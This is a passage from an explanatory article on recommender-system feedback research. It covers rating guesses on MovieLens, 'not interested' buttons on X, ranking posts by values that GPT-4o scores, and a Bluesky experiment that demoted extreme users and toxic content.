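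Selection is harder to rule out. Members later rated 10.2 per cent of the films they had guessed at five stars and 0.6 per cent of those they had guessed at one star. When the rated films were weighted to resemble the unrated ones, the guesses still did better than matrix factorisation, at 0.75 against 0.53. That weighting works only if the recorded facts explain which members rate which films.

A guess gives the system an estimate of the missing outcome for an item it hasn't yet recommended, and a star rating is closer to a considered verdict than a click is. But the method takes many prompts. MovieLens showed about 5,450 for every usable pair of guess and rating. Few people would answer the question before a twenty-second clip, though it makes sense before a two-hour film. The system also can't tell from the guess whether the person would have watched the film anyway. The guess isn't fully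 independent of the recommender, either. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on MovieLens in which Guy Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations shift people's expectations.

### Buttons, settings and chosen values

Users can also give feedback without waiting for a survey. Some controls are filters. Muting a word on X, for example, is supposed to remove posts containing it, whatever their score. A "not interested" button usually gives the ranker another response to learn from, so its effect depends on what the model infers from it.

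With X's published weight of −43.2, the effect could be strong. If a user presses the button on one post and the model raises its estimate for a similar post from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the similar post loses about 0.086 points, more than the whole score of the tram photograph in the first example. But if the model treats the press as applying only to that post, the rest of the feed stays the same, so the weight alone doesn't show that the button works in practice.

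A company could test whether a "not interested" button reduces similar posts by ignoring a random share of presses and counting how many such posts people see afterwards. Counting presses alone wouldn't show this. *USM* (2024) describes a survey-trained model that corrects for bias in the answers and aims to limit bad experiences. After its launch, dislikes fell by 2.57 per cent and reports by 1.75 per cent. Like the drop in "not interested" feedback in the test by Bakhshi and colleagues, these declines suggest that the feed contained less that people wanted to reject, but they don't show that pressing a button improved the feed of the person who pressed it.

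A button press shows that the user rejects an item, which scrolling past doesn't. It doesn't show what to recommend instead or why the user rejected the item. The reason might be the topic, the author or having seen the post five times already. According to *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026), people who lack better controls develop their own theories of how a feed works. Some like posts they don't care about, hoping to push out others. The system records those likes as interest, which makes the log less accurate.

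Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, give people more direct control by letting them rank X posts by the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used. The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's overall score is the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

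Suppose a post about volunteer firefighters scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, while a post about a promotion scores 1 and 6. If a user sets the weight for caring to 1 and for achievement to −0.5, the posts' totals are 4 and −2, so the firefighter post ranks first. With weights of 0 and 1, the totals are 2 and 6, and the promotion post ranks first. GPT-4o's scores differed from the consensus of human raters by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for a typical individual rater.

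In the first experiment, 141 people each saw two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent by chance. They always recognised feeds ranked by the preservation of nature, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others (47.1 per cent). In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight of each value themselves. They recognised the resulting feed less often as they adjusted more values, though the decline levelled off.

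The sliders changed the feeds a great deal. The average rank correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, so the two agreed on only about 53 per cent of pairs of posts. But users who recognise that a feed contains more caring don't necessarily prefer it, and those who prefer it may not be glad later that they read it.

The system also only ranks posts that X had already chosen for the "For You" feed. In the first experiment, it picked the top 20 from about 270 of these posts. A post that X's ranker had left out couldn't appear, however well it fitted the user's values.

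Kolluri and colleagues offer a larger choice of 78 values, ranging from compassion to humour, through a browser extension that reorders X as people use it. In an experiment with 257 people, those given the full list could express what they wanted more precisely than those given a list from a single theory. The researchers also checked 12 of the values, and the language model's judgements of whether a value was present matched those of human raters 81.2 per cent of the time.

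When people choose values, they give the system a stated preference that it can apply to any post, including new ones with no responses, without asking them about each one. The system still doesn't collect their judgments of the posts it then shows them. A feed may also have helped shape the values people choose, and the system has no protection against that earlier influence.

### Reducing the influence of extreme users

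A platform can also change what it promotes without asking each person anything. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an experiment of this kind, led by William Brady and published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky, all of them Democrats or Republicans, for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the team wrote three and assigned people to them at random:

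- An engagement-based feed imitated those on X and Facebook.
- A chronological feed served as the comparison.
- A "diversified extremity" feed moved down posts by people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear, and made constructive discussion more likely.

The engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

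The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and its users judged other people's standards more accurately. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. This is evidence against the idea that people enjoy a platform less once it stops promoting outrage.

Brady attributes the improvement to limiting a small number of extreme users, who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. The experiment alone can't show this, because the diversified feed also directly changed the ranking of toxic and constructive posts. Separating the causes would require a fourth feed whose only change was to rank the most frequent posters lower. Bluesky's users also lean left, and like the experiments on X and Facebook, this one can't show how people would change their posts if a platform ranked everyone's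 feed this way.

Unlike a survey of a single feed, the experiment estimates how people would have fared on average with a different feed. But it can't show which posts a particular reader would have been better off missing, and a rule against extreme posting may hide posts that the reader would have valued.
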